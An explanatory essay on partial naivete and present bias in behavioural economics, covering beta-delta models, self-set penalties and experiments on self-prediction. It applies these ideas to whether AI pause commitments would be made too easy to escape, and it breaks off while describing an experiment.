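# Partial naivete and weak commitment: would policymakers choose AI pauses that are too easy to escape?

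## What is partial naivete, and why might it matter for a pause on AI?

Partial naivete is a term from behavioural economics for underestimating a self-control problem that you know you have. A partially naive person knows she puts off unpleasant tasks and expects to do so again, but underestimates how strong the temptation will be. The mistake matters most when she tries to bind herself in advance, because she has to judge how much restraint she will need later. Economists have looked for it in savers, smokers, students and gym members. It might also affect governments and companies that promise to halt work on artificial intelligence (AI) if the technology becomes too dangerous, because whoever writes the promise has to guess how unwelcome it will be when it has to be kept.

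### Present bias

The mistake comes from present bias, the habit of giving extra weight to immediate costs and benefits, which leads people to reverse plans they made in advance. O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* (1999) illustrates this with a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. It suggests that virtually everyone asked on 1 February would choose the seven hours, but that most people asked on 1 April would put the work off, even though waiting adds an hour. That example relies on introspection, but experiments have found similar reversals. In one by Read and van Leeuwen, summarised in Laibson's *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (2018), 74% of subjects chose fruit over chocolate for the following week, but 70% chose chocolate when they were going to eat it at once.

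Economists usually write present bias down with two parameters, β (beta) and δ (delta). In the notation of Sarver (2024), in *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, a person at time t tries to maximise

Uₜ = uₜ + βδuₜ₊₁ + βδ²uₜ₊₂ + βδ³uₜ₊₃ + …

where uₜ is her well-being in period t. The parameter δ captures ordinary impatience: each further period of delay shrinks a benefit by the same factor. The parameter β is the weight on everything after the present, relative to the present, and it applies once, however far off the benefit lies. If β equals 1, the formula reduces to the standard model of discounting, in which people stick to their plans. If β is below 1, they have present bias.

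Suppose a person loses 10 units of utility on the day they do a task and gains 15 a month later. Let δ = 1 and β = 0.6, so that all the discounting comes from β.

| When she weighs the task | Cost of 10 counts as | Return of 15 counts as | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month ahead | −6 | +9 | +3 |
| On the day | −10 | +9 | −1 |

A month ahead, the cost and the return are both in the future, so β shrinks both, the task looks worth doing, and she plans it for next month. When the month comes, the cost is in the present and counts in full, so the total drops below zero and she puts the task off, even though neither the task nor what she knows about it has changed. Doing it *next* month is now worth +3 again, so she may well make the same plan again.

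The reversal can be partial. Laibson gives an example where effort e brings an immediate burden of e²/2 and a later benefit of e. A person planning ahead wants e = 1, but when the time comes she chooses e = β, so someone with β = 0.6 does 60% of the work she had intended.

### Sophisticated, naive and partially naive

Before the formula existed, Strotz (1955) argued in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* that people who are free to reconsider a plan will generally not follow it. They will stick to it only if they discount all future dates at a constant rate, because only then does the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 look the same in 1957 as it did in 1956. Strotz considered only cases where everything people expected about their desires and means has come true, so someone who drops a plan because of real news has not shown present bias.

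Phelps and Pollak introduced the β-δ formula in 1968 to describe how much one generation cares about the next. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, used it to model conflict within a single person, whom he treated as a sequence of selves, each in control for one period. His consumer foresees the conflict. Other economists had assumed that people do not foresee it, and O'Donoghue and Rabin compared the two assumptions in a 1999 article. Their *Choice and Procrastination*, a 2000 working paper published the following year, gave the first formal treatment of partial naivete, which lies between the two.

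They added one symbol, β̂ (beta-hat), for the value of β that a person expects to have in the future. A sophisticated person foresees her present bias exactly, so β̂ = β. A naive person expects no future bias, so β̂ = 1, although she will still be biased. A partially naive person expects some bias, but less than she will have, so her β̂ is between β and 1.

In the example above, the three can have identical preferences (β = 0.6) and make quite different forecasts:

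- The sophisticated person predicts that next month she will value the task at −1 and refuse it. Foresight alone doesn't get the task done, because she values it at −1 today as well. What it gives her is a reason to bind herself.
- The naive person predicts a value of +5 next month (the full 15 minus 10) and feels no need for any help.
- A partially naive person with β̂ = 0.7 predicts +0.5. She expects a struggle and thinks she'll win it. With β̂ = 0.65 she predicts −0.25, so she does see a refusal coming, but a much more half-hearted one than the refusal that will actually occur.

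A β of 0.6 is a strong bias, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow. Laibson reports an estimate of 0.927 from an experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, in which subjects scheduled and then rescheduled tedious work. With that value, doing the task today is worth about +3.9, but doing it next month is worth about +4.6. So a person who trusts herself to do it next month will wait, and then face the same comparison again. Her belief about her future behavior therefore matters a great deal. O'Donoghue and Rabin showed that, for tasks with immediate costs, even a tiny present bias can severely harm a naive person, while a sophisticated person loses little from a small one.

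O'Donoghue and Rabin found that even slight naivete can lead to severe procrastination. In any given situation, a person needs a certain minimum of naivete to procrastinate severely, but for any degree of naivete, however slight, there are situations in which she will. They assumed that a partially naive person is certain of her wrong forecast and either never fully learns from her failures or learns that she has a general problem but keeps underrating it case by case. They thought this was realistic, but a group with good records and frank critics might do better.

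### Commitment and exit cost

Someone who expects to go back on a plan can try to stop herself by making a commitment, which here means a step taken now that removes a future option or makes it less attractive. Strotz described both kinds when he wrote of a man who binds his future conduct "irrevocably or by contriving a penalty for his future self". He opened his article with the passage in the *Odyssey* where Odysseus, about to sail past the Sirens, tells his crew to tie him up and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release.

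Most commitments are less absolute than that. They differ in their exit cost, which can be lost money, a damaged reputation, a legal penalty or a burdensome procedure. Strotz mentioned Christmas clubs, which were savings schemes that people joined despite poor returns, and his own choice to receive his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. American retirement accounts such as 401(k) plans charge savers a penalty for withdrawing early. Laibson gives the example of telling three colleagues that he will pay each of them $1,000 if he fails to finish a draft by Friday night. Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, in *Commitment Contracts*, distinguish soft commitments, which carry only psychological costs, from hard ones, which carry actual costs.

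The penalty for backing out of a commitment can differ in practice from the penalty on paper. Laibson's colleagues, for example, might let him off. His 1997 model rules out contracts that would force a consumer to hand over part of next year's income to be saved, because they would be hard to enforce too. The consumer would later want to renegotiate, and American courts generally wouldn't enforce the penalty for breaking the contract. American contract law aims to compensate the injured party, and an outside agent who doesn't receive the consumer's savings has lost nothing. So a penalty needs someone who has the power to collect it and, preferably, a reason to do so.

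Schilbach (2020), in *Psychology and Economics*, uses a strict test of whether a person wants to be bound. She must be willing to pay something to make an option more expensive for herself, even if she gets nothing else in return and has no strategic purpose towards other people. Few everyday arrangements clearly pass this test. Laibson pointed out, for example, that over two-thirds of the $28.5 trillion in domestic assets that American households held at the end of 1994 were hard to turn into cash, but people also buy houses to live in. Strotz thought people bind themselves far less often than they otherwise would because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, and so are willing to give something up to keep their options open.

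Schilbach notes that naivete can lead a person to reject a commitment device that would help her, because she sees no need for it, or to accept one that doesn't work. Partially naive people may be especially prone to the second mistake, since they recognize that they need a restraint but underestimate how strong it must be.

### A pause as a commitment

A pause mechanism is a rule that stops AI training or deployment when a stated condition, the trigger, is met. The trigger might be a test result showing that a model can substantially help someone build a biological weapon. The rule has to specify what stops, such as the training of any larger model or only the sale of the current one. It also has to name who decides that the trigger has been met and who may lift the halt, such as the developer's executives, an outside evaluator or a regulator. The rule also affects how hard the halt is to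 escape, whether or not the people who wrote it considered this.

Imagine two rules with the same trigger and the same halt. The first is a company policy that the chief executive can amend by posting a new version online. Abandoning it costs some embarrassment and perhaps a few resignations. The second is a statute under which only a regulator may end the halt, with heavy fines for anyone who trains a model in the meantime, so that abandoning it takes a vote in the legislature. On the day of signing the two might earn the same headlines. The difference shows when somebody wants to get out. (This is no idle worry: Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, dropped a published promise to pause in February 2026.)

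A pause resembles the task in the example. It immediately reduces revenue, leaves computing equipment idle and lets competitors gain ground, while its main benefit, a lower chance of disaster, comes later. To someone writing the rule a year or two ahead, the drawbacks and the benefit are both distant, and the pause looks worthwhile. When the pause is triggered, the drawbacks become immediate and reluctance follows. Someone who foresaw all of that reluctance could make the pause hard enough to abandon, but someone who foresaw only part of it may, in good faith, make it too easy.

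People may procrastinate even when the stakes are high. In their model of a person who chooses among several tasks, O'Donoghue and Rabin showed that greater importance can make procrastination *worse*, because it encourages more ambitious plans, which take more effort to start. The result requires present bias, some naivete and more than one option, and even then it doesn't always hold. A policymaker who keeps deferring a modest pause in favour of a better-designed one next year would fit this pattern rather well.

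There can be sound reasons to delay a pause. The forum post *AI pause the case for ASAP* lists several that advocates of a later pause seem to have in mind, including that a last-minute pause would leave researchers with the most advanced models for safety work. The post disputes these reasons, arguing in part that stopping takes time. People can hold either view without present bias, so a late or weak pause doesn't prove that the policymakers who chose it misjudged themselves.

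This argument extends a theory of individual behaviour to institutions, and the extension could fail. The person who breaks a diet is the same person who planned it, but the minister who ends a pause may belong to a different party from the minister who signed it. The mathematics can still be applied, because Phelps and Pollak devised the formula for successive generations. Strotz, too, compared a person over time to a family of brothers who control an estate in turn, each with his own favourites. But the evidence about β̂ doesn't automatically carry over, because it concerns people's forecasts of themselves. For a pause, the matching quantity is a forecast, by the policymaker who designs it, of how later officeholders will behave. People may be better or worse at that than at predicting themselves.

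Baddeley (2019), in *Behavioural Macroeconomic Policy*, offers a precedent by applying β̂ to the officials who set monetary policy. The naive policymaker believes she is choosing well for the long term and doesn't notice when her choices are inconsistent. A policymaker Baddeley calls resolute binds herself to an inflation target with sanctions for missing it, though Baddeley adds that sanctions on central bankers have been hard to apply. The analysis is theoretical and doesn't measure any official's β̂.

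Baddeley also distinguishes two causes of broken promises that look alike from outside. Behavioural present bias is her term for the kind described so far. Institutional present bias can arise even among people who discount the future consistently. For example, a central bank promises low inflation, but once the public expects it, the bank can gain by breaking the promise to boost spending and jobs. The bank's incentives changed because the public responded to its promise, not because the bank misjudged itself. A government that abandons an AI pause because a rival country kept training might be in the same position, in which case understanding its own psychology better wouldn't have helped.

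No study seems yet to have modelled or measured partial naivete about an AI pause. *Humanity needs a Ulysses Pact for AI*, a forum post, comes close to the idea, using the story of Ulysses tied to the mast to ask how people might bind their own future decisions about AI. An academic paper, *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019), considers an artificial general intelligence that cannot trust its future self to carry out its plans. That is a separate question from whether the people who would have to stop building such machines can predict their own reluctance to stop. The direct evidence on how well people predict their own behaviour comes from much more ordinary settings.

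## Why would someone who half foresees their own delay choose too weak a commitment?

A partially naive person knows she needs some restraint, but in the simplest models she chooses one that is not quite strong enough. The restraint then fails completely instead of giving her almost the full benefit, and she also incurs the penalty.

*When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) derives this result for a person trying to save. (The model accompanies a field experiment in the Philippines, where 55% of the people who signed a savings contract with a self-chosen penalty broke it.) John's assumption about how a partially naive person thinks comes from O'Donoghue and Rabin, who have her reason in two steps. She first predicts her future behaviour by working out what a sophisticated person with bias β̂ would do. She then picks the action she likes best today, at her true β, given that prediction. O'Donoghue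 and Rabin call the resulting plan a perception-perfect strategy. They also require that what she expects to do on a given day, if she hasn't done the task by then, stays the same from one day to the next. Her only mistake is her estimate of her own bias, and she reasons correctly from it.

### A saver who sets her own penalty

John's saver wants something that costs more than she earns in one period, such as a term's school fees. She earns 1 in each of two periods, so amounts are measured in units of one period's income. She can't borrow, and her savings earn no interest. The good costs p, which is between 1 and 2, and its value to her, b, is more than p. To buy it in period 2, she has to save p − 1 in period 1.

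In each period there is also a chance λ (lambda) that she loses her income. If that happens even once, she can't afford the good and spends whatever she has. John also reads λ more broadly, as the chance that the saver will have *any* good reason to drop the plan, meaning one that doesn't come from present bias.

Before all this there is a planning stage, period 0, at which she may attach a penalty D to failing to save. When period 1 comes, and she still has her income, she compares two totals:

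Saving: (2 − p) + β[λ(p − 1) + (1 − λ)b]

Spending: 1 + β(1 − λ) − D

If she saves, she has 2 − p left to spend now. Next period she either loses her income and lives on her savings, or keeps it and buys the good. If she spends, she enjoys her whole income now, expects 1 − λ next period, and pays the penalty. Rearranging, she saves only if

D ≥ (p − 1) − β[λ(p − 1) + (1 − λ)(b − 1)]

The first term on the right is what she gives up today by saving, and the second is the return she expects tomorrow, scaled down by β. The penalty has to make up the difference, so the right-hand side is the required exit cost, the smallest that would keep her to the plan. John writes it as Dmin. If it is zero or negative, she will save without a penalty.

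She avoids an enormous penalty because she may incur it through no fault of her own. If she loses her income in period 1, she can't save, and John assumes that she incurs the penalty anyway. He points out that many real penalties work this way, such as embarrassment in front of friends or losing access to future loans. Each extra unit of penalty therefore adds λ units to her expected loss, so she chooses a penalty just large enough to make her save. John notes that without this risk she could choose an infinitely large penalty and expect never to incur it.

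She then signs if her expected penalty, λDmin, is no larger than her expected gain from the plan, (1 − λ)²(b − p). That gain is the surplus from the good multiplied by the chance that she loses no income in either period.

### Three savers with the same bias

With p = 1.8, b = 2 and λ = 0.1, the required exit cost is 0.8 − 0.98β, so a saver with β = 0.6 needs a penalty of 0.212, about a fifth of a period's income. The penalty she actually sets depends on β̂.

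A sophisticated saver sets 0.212. In period 1 this makes saving exactly as attractive as spending, and in the model she then saves. (A cautious person would add a sliver to the penalty to break the tie.)

A saver with β̂ = 0.75 puts her forecast into the same formula and gets 0.065. She sets that penalty and expects it to work. When period 1 comes, she prefers spending to saving by 0.212. The penalty only reduces this gap to 0.147, so she defaults, pays the penalty, and never gets the good.

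A saver whose β̂ is above about 0.816 (0.8 divided by 0.98) expects to save without a penalty, so she sets none. She is wrong and, like the saver who foresaw part of the problem, she doesn't save. But she ends up better off than that saver because she has no penalty to pay.

### Why a very small mistake is enough

Suppose a saver is almost perfectly self-aware, with β̂ = 0.601. She sets a penalty of 0.211, which is about a thousandth too small, and she defaults, just like the saver who set 0.065. John proves that the same thing happens for every β̂ above β at which a person signs. She chooses the smallest penalty she believes is sufficient, and because she underestimates her bias, that penalty is always too small.

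This is compatible with O'Donoghue and Rabin's finding that in any given situation it takes a certain minimum of naivete to procrastinate severely, though the two look at odds. An example from Sarver helps show why both hold. A student with β = 0.5 has to finish a term paper in one of four periods, and the sacrifice it requires rises from 3 to 5, then 8, then 13. She can't bind herself. If she is sophisticated, or partially naive with β̂ below about 0.615, she finishes in the second period. With β̂ between 0.615 and 0.625 she does better, finishing in the first, because she expects that otherwise she'd leave it until the third. She puts the paper off to the last period, when the sacrifice is 13, only if her β̂ is above 0.625.

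The student's slight naivete is harmless because she faces only a few choices, and in each one option is clearly better to her. For example, she will skip the first period if she expects to do the work in the second, because a cost of 3 now feels worse than a later cost of 5 discounted by half. A small error in β̂ doesn't change her forecast of any later choice. Sarver proves that in every fixed problem of this kind, a partially naive person behaves exactly as a sophisticated one would if β̂ is close enough to β.

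How close β̂ must be to β to prevent repeated delay depends on the task, though. Suppose someone with β = 0.6 faces a task that costs 10 whenever she does it, and whose benefit shrinks by a fixed amount with each period of delay. She prefers to wait one more period if waiting shrinks the benefit by less than 6.67. If her β̂ is 0.65, she believes that her future self will refuse to wait when the loss is 5.38 or more. So if each delay loses between 5.38 and 6.67, she keeps putting the task off while expecting to do it next time. With β̂ = 0.61, that range narrows to between 6.39 and 6.67, and it disappears only when β̂ equals β. A slightly naive person therefore keeps delaying in this way only if the loss from each delay happens to fall within a narrow range.

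The saver creates the problem herself, without any bad luck, by choosing the smallest penalty she thinks will work. This puts her future self at what she believes is the point where saving and spending are equally attractive, so any error in her estimate can decide which she does. An engineer who built a bridge to bear only the expected load would be in the same position.

### Coming closer to the truth can make things worse

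The almost sophisticated saver also loses more than the others. The table gives results from the same example for savers who all have β = 0.6. The last two columns compare each outcome with the outcome when no commitment is offered.

| β̂ | Penalty she sets | Gain she expects | What she actually gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.212 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| 0.61 | 0.202 | 0.142 | −0.202 |
| 0.65 | 0.163 | 0.146 | −0.163 |
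| 0.75 | 0.065 | 0.156 | −0.065 |
| 0.82 or more | none | 0 | 0 |

Each saver in the table understands herself better than the one in the row below and sets a larger penalty. The penalty works only for the saver in the top row, who has the best outcome. Among the others, a larger penalty means a larger loss, so the saver in the second row has the worst outcome.

Heidhues and Kőszegi (2009), in *Futile Attempts at Self-Control*, had already found this pattern in a model of harmful consumption. In one of their examples, a gambler can put herself on the exclusion lists of as many casinos as she likes. To gamble, she must then travel to the nearest casino that will still admit her. Signing more lists makes that journey longer but takes more effort, so she too signs only as many as she thinks she needs to keep her away. If she has underestimated her future craving at all, she makes the journey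 and gambles anyway, and the effort of signing up is wasted. In another example, someone buys too small a bag of crisps for a football match, drives to the supermarket at half time for more, and so both gains the weight and misses the start of the second half.

Excessive pessimism is less harmful in their model. A gambler who thinks her bias is somewhat worse than it is (β̂ below β) pays for more restraint than she needs, but the restraint works. She might decide that self-control costs too much and buy none, but only if she is extremely pessimistic. Because underestimating the bias can do much more harm than overestimating it by the same amount, a person unsure of her estimate has a reason to err towards too strong a commitment.

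Heidhues and Kőszegi conclude that teaching people about their taste for immediate gratification can make them worse off. If a course lowered the saver's β̂ from 0.75 to 0.65, she would set a penalty of 0.163 instead of 0.065 and would still forfeit it.

Both models measure welfare by the planner's preferences, and one might object that the preferences of the self who wants to spend or gamble should count too. Counting them would not change the conclusion about failed commitments. A saver who defaults consumes what she would have without a contract, minus the penalty, so she is worse off by both the planner's and the spender's standards. The objection has more force against successful commitments, because the sophisticated saver's period 1 self would rather have had no contract.

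Liu, Andersen and Bhattacharya, in *On the Commitment Needs of Partially Naive Agents*, reach a related result for government-provided commitments. In their model of saving, tighter commitment makes fully sophisticated people happier but doesn't necessarily do the same for partially naive people, who may be happier than sophisticated people when the government's restrictions are slack. If that is right, the people who most underestimate their bias may not be the ones asking for stronger rules.

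### When slight naivete does little harm

Heidhues and Kőszegi show that the sharp result weakens when any one of three features of these models is missing: the person can fine-tune her penalty, she either keeps to the plan or doesn't, and she is certain of her forecast.

Savers may not be able to fine-tune their penalty. If the bank offers only penalties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the saver with β̂ = 0.61, who thinks she needs 0.202, has to take 0.3. That is more than the 0.212 she really needs, so she saves, thanks to a safety margin she didn't intend. The saver with β̂ = 0.65 thinks she needs 0.163, takes 0.2, and fails. Fixed sizes therefore tend to help people who are nearly sophisticated, but how many they help depends on which sizes are offered. If the smallest penalty were 0.25, everyone in this example who signed would save. Everyone who signed would default if the only penalty were 0.2,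 though the few who saw that it was too little would stay away. A minimum penalty also puts some people off, so whether to impose one on purpose is a separate question. Someone drafting an AI pause often has a similarly coarse choice, ranging from a company policy to a statute, with little chance to adjust the exit cost by a few per cent.

The behaviour may also be a matter of degree. The person in Laibson's effort example plans e = 1 but does only e = β. Suppose she agrees in advance to pay r for each unit by which she falls short of 1. The penalty raises her effort to β + r, so she needs r = 1 − β to reach 1. If she is partially naive, she believes her β is β̂ and sets r = 1 − β̂. With β = 0.6 and β̂ = 0.75, she sets a rate of 0.25 and achieves 0.85, compared with 0.6 without the penalty.

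This person makes the same mistake as the saver but still comes out ahead. Counting the penalty she pays, her net gain over having no commitment is (1 − β̂)²/2, or about 0.03 when β̂ = 0.75. The gain grows as β̂ falls towards β, so in this case understanding herself better always helps her. Similarly, when penalties rise with the size of the lapse, as when health-conscious friends disapprove more the more someone smokes, John expects partially naive people to choose rates that are too low but probably to be better off than with no penalty. Heidhues and Kőszegi agree that a penalty below the ideal can greatly reduce the problem when behaviour is continuous, but they add that a person who becomes more pessimistic, while still choosing too little punishment, can make herself worse off.

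Behaviour that could vary smoothly doesn't always do so in practice. Heidhues and Kőszegi mention their own related work showing that profit-maximising firms may set prices that jump at certain points, because that is the most effective way to take advantage of partially naive customers. A pause on AI could be all-or-nothing or a matter of degree. A rule that halts all training is either in force or lifted, which resembles the saver's problem. If a rule instead limits how fast a developer scales up its models, the developer could exceed the limit by a little or a lot, and a weak penalty might still limit how far it goes over.

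The third feature is that O'Donoghue and Rabin's partially naive person is certain of her β̂. In an alternative that Heidhues and Kőszegi trace to Eliaz and Spiegler and to Asheim, she gives some probability to her true β and the rest to having no bias. Heidhues and Kőszegi generalise this by letting the rest fall on any milder bias. They find that she chooses a penalty that works if she gives enough probability to her true β, and that giving it more probability never harms her.

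In John's example, even a slight doubt would lead the saver to choose a large enough penalty. Suppose she thinks her β is probably 0.75 but might be 0.6, which is its true value. She can set a penalty of 0.065, which works only if her β is 0.75, or one of 0.212, which works in either case. The larger penalty costs her little extra, because with λ = 0.1 she expects to pay it only one time in ten. With the smaller one, she risks losing both the good and the penalty. The larger penalty is the better choice if she thinks the chance that her β is 0.6 is more than one in fifteen.

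Probabilistic beliefs can change which penalty a saver chooses, even if they are too optimistic on average. O'Donoghue and Rabin doubted that such beliefs would change their qualitative results much, and they may be right about procrastination. But a saver who puts 90% on a β of 0.75 and 10% on 0.6 is too optimistic on average and still chooses a penalty that protects her. Her beliefs do have to extend as far as her true β, however. Heidhues and Kőszegi show that if her beliefs are spread densely over a narrow range that stops just short of it, she will guard against the worst case she can imagine and fail by a small margin, as before.

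The amount of doubt she needs also depends on how much a strong penalty would hurt her. If λ, her chance of having a legitimate reason to drop the plan, is 0.3 instead of 0.1, the probability she has to give the truth rises from about 7% to about 26%. People who are more likely to have a good reason to quit therefore need to take their own weakness much more seriously before they will choose a strong penalty.

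Another exception depends on why people want to bind themselves. In the models so far, a penalty is useful only if it changes what the person does. Heidhues and Kőszegi also adapt a model by Gul and Pesendorfer in which temptation is unpleasant even to those who resist it. A dieter might pay to keep cake out of the house because she dislikes spending the evening resisting it. A larger penalty then brings some relief even when she would have behaved well anyway, so she chooses one larger than the bare minimum, which still works if she is slightly wrong about herself, and so the jump at full sophistication disappears. Someone who is much more wrong about herself can still choose a penalty that is too small, and a little more self-knowledge still makes her worse off.

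### Who is most willing to sign

Among the savers who know that they need help, the more naive expect to gain more, as the table's column of expected gains shows. The benefit of a successful plan, (1 − λ)²(b − p), doesn't depend on β̂. Only the expected cost of the penalty does, and a more naive saver expects that cost to be lower because she thinks a smaller penalty will be enough.

With λ = 0.1 this doesn't affect who signs, because the penalty never costs enough to deter anyone. It does matter when λ = 0.3. Suppose two savers both have a severe bias, β = 0.45. The sophisticated one works out that she needs a penalty of 0.377. She has a 30% chance of paying it through bad luck, so its average cost is 0.113. That is more than the 0.098 the plan is worth, so she rightly declines. The other believes her β is 0.6 (β̂ = 0.6). She thinks a penalty of 0.236 is enough, at an average cost of 0.071,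 so she signs, defaults and loses the 0.236.

The relationship doesn't hold at high values of β̂. With these numbers, a saver whose β̂ exceeds about 0.85 expects to save unaided, so doesn't sign. Those who sign have a β̂ between about 0.50 and 0.85. Among people with the same true bias, the sophisticated may stay away because they know what an effective contract would cost them, and the fully naive because they see no need for one. The partially naive are the most willing to sign, and all of them will fail. John's model therefore doesn't support the common-sense idea that anyone who volunteers for a restraint must know themselves well. Some signers do, but only those whose bias is mild enough that they can afford an effective penalty.

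John suggests that the keen signers haven't learned better from their own past because experience may teach them only part of what they need to know. A saver who has repeatedly failed to save on her own can conclude that her β is below the level needed to save unaided, about 0.816 in the first example. She then knows that she needs help, but not how much, and she may never have seen how she behaves when she faces a penalty. Her failures can therefore turn her from a fully naive person, who signs nothing, into a partially naive one, who signs a contract too weak to make her save.

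## How much of their own future delay do people foresee?

In John's savings example, a person with β = 0.6 signs a contract only if her β̂ is below about 0.816. Her bias lowers the weight she gives the future by 0.4, and she has to foresee at least 0.184 of that reduction, or about 46%. So whether people choose weak commitments or none depends partly on how much of their bias they foresee, which economists have tried to measure.

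### Measuring the forecast

Watching someone put off work gives evidence about β but none about β̂, because sophisticated and naive people can both delay. To separate the two, a researcher needs three numbers from each person: how much she would like to do on a later date, how much she predicts she will choose to do when the date comes, and how much she then chooses. In Laibson's effort example, these are 1, β̂ and β. The share of her bias that she foresees is

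(1 − β̂) / (1 − β)

If β = 0.6 and β̂ = 0.75, a person expects to fall short of her plan by 0.25 but actually falls short by 0.4, so she foresees 62.5% of the shortfall.

Researchers have increasingly studied this with tedious work instead of money. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) point out in *Working Over Time* that several experiments with dated payments had failed to find the usual reversals, and that such experiments have well-known flaws. For example, participants may doubt that a later payment will arrive, or may offset it by borrowing or saving elsewhere, which is harder to do with tedious work.

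Paying people for accurate predictions can also distort what they predict. A participant can earn the bonus by making her forecast come true, and if she realises this, she may forecast a lot of work to push herself into doing it. In *Asymmetric Naïveté*, Fedyk (2016) dealt with this by offering only 10 to 40 cents per correct prediction, and only to half of the participants. The results were similar with and without the bonus.

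Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, followed 100 participants for seven weeks. At various wages, they chose how many transcription tasks to do immediately and how many to do on later dates. They also predicted how many tasks they would choose when the work had to start at once. They chose 10–12% fewer tasks for the present than for any future date, which gives an estimated β of 0.83.

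Their predictions allowed for very little of this drop. Augenblick and Rabin estimate that participants understood no more than 24% of their present bias, which puts β̂ at about 0.96 or higher. A version of the abstract on Rabin's website gives a range of 9–18%, based on individual estimates, or a β̂ of roughly 0.97 to 0.98. For example, someone might want to do 50 tasks next week but choose only 44 or 45 when the day comes. If she foresees 24% of the drop, she predicts about 49.

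Participants also agreed to 4–12% fewer tasks right after finishing some work than right before starting it. Augenblick and Rabin attribute this to projection bias, people's tendency to assume that they will feel in the future much as they do now. At the upper end, this effect is as large as the present bias.

### Gym members

People choose a gym contract based partly on how often they expect to go. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) studied 7,752 members of three New England health clubs over three years. At two of the clubs, customers could pay $70 to $85 a month until they cancelled, pay for a year in advance at a discount, or buy a ten-visit pass for $100. Customers who chose the monthly contract and paid at least $70 went an average of 4.36 times a month during their first six months. That comes to $17.27 a visit, and 80% of them would have paid less with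 ten-visit passes.

A sophisticated member might overpay for a flat fee on purpose, because it's easier to go when each extra visit is free. But she would have no reason to keep paying long after she had stopped going. Cancelling took only a letter or a trip to the club, yet on average 2.31 full months passed between a member's last visit and the end of her contract, at a cost of $187. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculated that a sophisticated person with β = 0.8 who had stopped going would take at most about five days to cancel. A naive person with β = 0.7, who keeps expecting to cancel soon, could take more than two months, as the members did. This calculation assumes complete naivete, so it doesn't show how much of their delay members foresaw.

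DellaVigna and Malmendier also surveyed 48 people at a shopping mall in California, who expected on average to visit their gyms 9.5 times in the following month. The New England members averaged 4.17 visits a month. The comparison is only suggestive because the two groups were different people in different regions.

In *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance* (2013), Acland and Levy collected forecasts and attendance records from the same people. They recruited 120 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, who said they had never regularly gone to a gym. They offered everyone $25 for one visit, and offered about half another $100 to go twice a week for a month. Before and after that month, both groups predicted how often they would go in later weeks. For some of those weeks, Acland and Levy asked them to imagine holding a coupon that paid between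 $1 and $7 for each day they went.

The table shows the average number of weekly visits for the group that didn't get the $100 offer.

| | Week without a coupon | Week with a coupon |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast before the month | 1.45 | 4.05 |
| Forecast after the month | 1.06 | 3.61 |
| Actual visits | 0.26 | 1.56 |

Acland and Levy conclude that people predicted their response to the payments fairly well and were wrong mainly about how often they would visit without payment. But the averages in the table show that, before the month, people expected a coupon to add 2.6 visits, and it added 1.3. This matters for commitment because someone who sets herself a penalty has to predict both how reluctant she will be and how much the penalty will change her behavior.

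Acland and Levy also asked people how much cash they would accept instead of each coupon, to estimate how much of their present bias they foresaw. Someone who expects to struggle to get to the gym may value a coupon at more than the cash she thinks she will collect, because it will help her go. If she expects no struggle, she will value it at less, because to collect the money she'll have to go on days when she thinks she would be right to stay at home. On average, people valued the coupons at less than their predicted earnings. From the size of this gap and the errors in the forecasts, Acland and Levy estimate that people foresaw one-third of their present bias. They couldn't estimate β itself, but if it is 0.7, a typical value in other studies, β̂ is 0.9.

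The estimate depends on the strong assumption that the help people expected from the coupon is the only reason for the gap. Dislike of risk would also make an uncertain payment worth less. Acland and Levy found no sign of this when they measured attitudes to risk, but they concede that their measure may have been uninformative.

### Other people's delays

People seem to be better at predicting delay in others than in themselves. Fedyk surveyed 57 students on the first day of an accounting course at the University of San Francisco. Each student had to choose a company to analyse and email the choice to the instructor by 2 April. No two students could have the same company, which gave them a reason to be early. On average, students predicted that they would send the email 22 days before the deadline and that their classmates would send it 9 days before. The actual average was 7 days before,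 and about a quarter of the students missed the deadline.

Fedyk then ran a four-week laboratory experiment in which participants identified characters on a screen. They chose about 3.3 fewer rounds of work when they had to start immediately than when they decided in advance. They predicted virtually none of this drop in themselves, but expected a drop of about 1.4 rounds in other participants, roughly 42% of the actual drop.

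A policymaker designing an AI pause may therefore be less naive about later officeholders than about herself, if she thinks of them as other people. But Fedyk's participants still underestimated other people's bias by more than half, and a policymaker may find it hard to view her own party with the same detachment.

### Biased, or just busier than expected?

Fedyk's accounting students may simply have underestimated how busy they would be in March. *Why Do We Procrastinate?* (Breig, Gibson and Shrader, 2020) shows that this kind of optimism can produce the same behaviour as present bias. Someone with no present bias (β = 1) who forgets to allow for problem sets and car trouble will also plan too much work and then put it off.

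Naivete about present bias is hardest to tell apart from overoptimism about free time when people appear most naive. A fully naive person predicts that she will do exactly what she plans, and so does someone who is too hopeful about her free time. Only a person who predicts that she'll do less than she would like shows that she knows she has a self-control problem. So the two laboratory experiments would have found roughly the same very low foresight if the participants had no present bias and had overestimated their free time that week.

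Some evidence goes against that reading. Augenblick and Rabin found that the amount of work people planned to do held up as the date approached and dropped only when the work was immediate. If people had gradually discovered how busy they were, their plans should have shrunk earlier. Surprises that arrive only on the day could still produce this pattern.

Breig and colleagues tested the two explanations by giving people information about their own past choices. Suppose a student learns that last Monday she put off work she had planned to do. If she is naive about her present bias, the news may lower her β̂ and make her more willing to commit herself. It won't change how she divides up her work, because her actual β hasn't changed. If she has been too optimistic about how much time she'll have, she'll expect a busier Monday and divide the work differently, so she will have less to put off.

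The main sample was 209 undergraduates, who had ten tasks a week to divide between Monday and Wednesday evenings. Each task was to move 19 on-screen sliders to set positions. The students divided the tasks on Monday morning and again that evening, just before starting. The morning's choice had a one in five chance of counting, which they could raise to four in five by accepting extra tasks. In the second week, about half first received a neutral summary of their earlier choices, which also compared their predicted and actual bedtimes.

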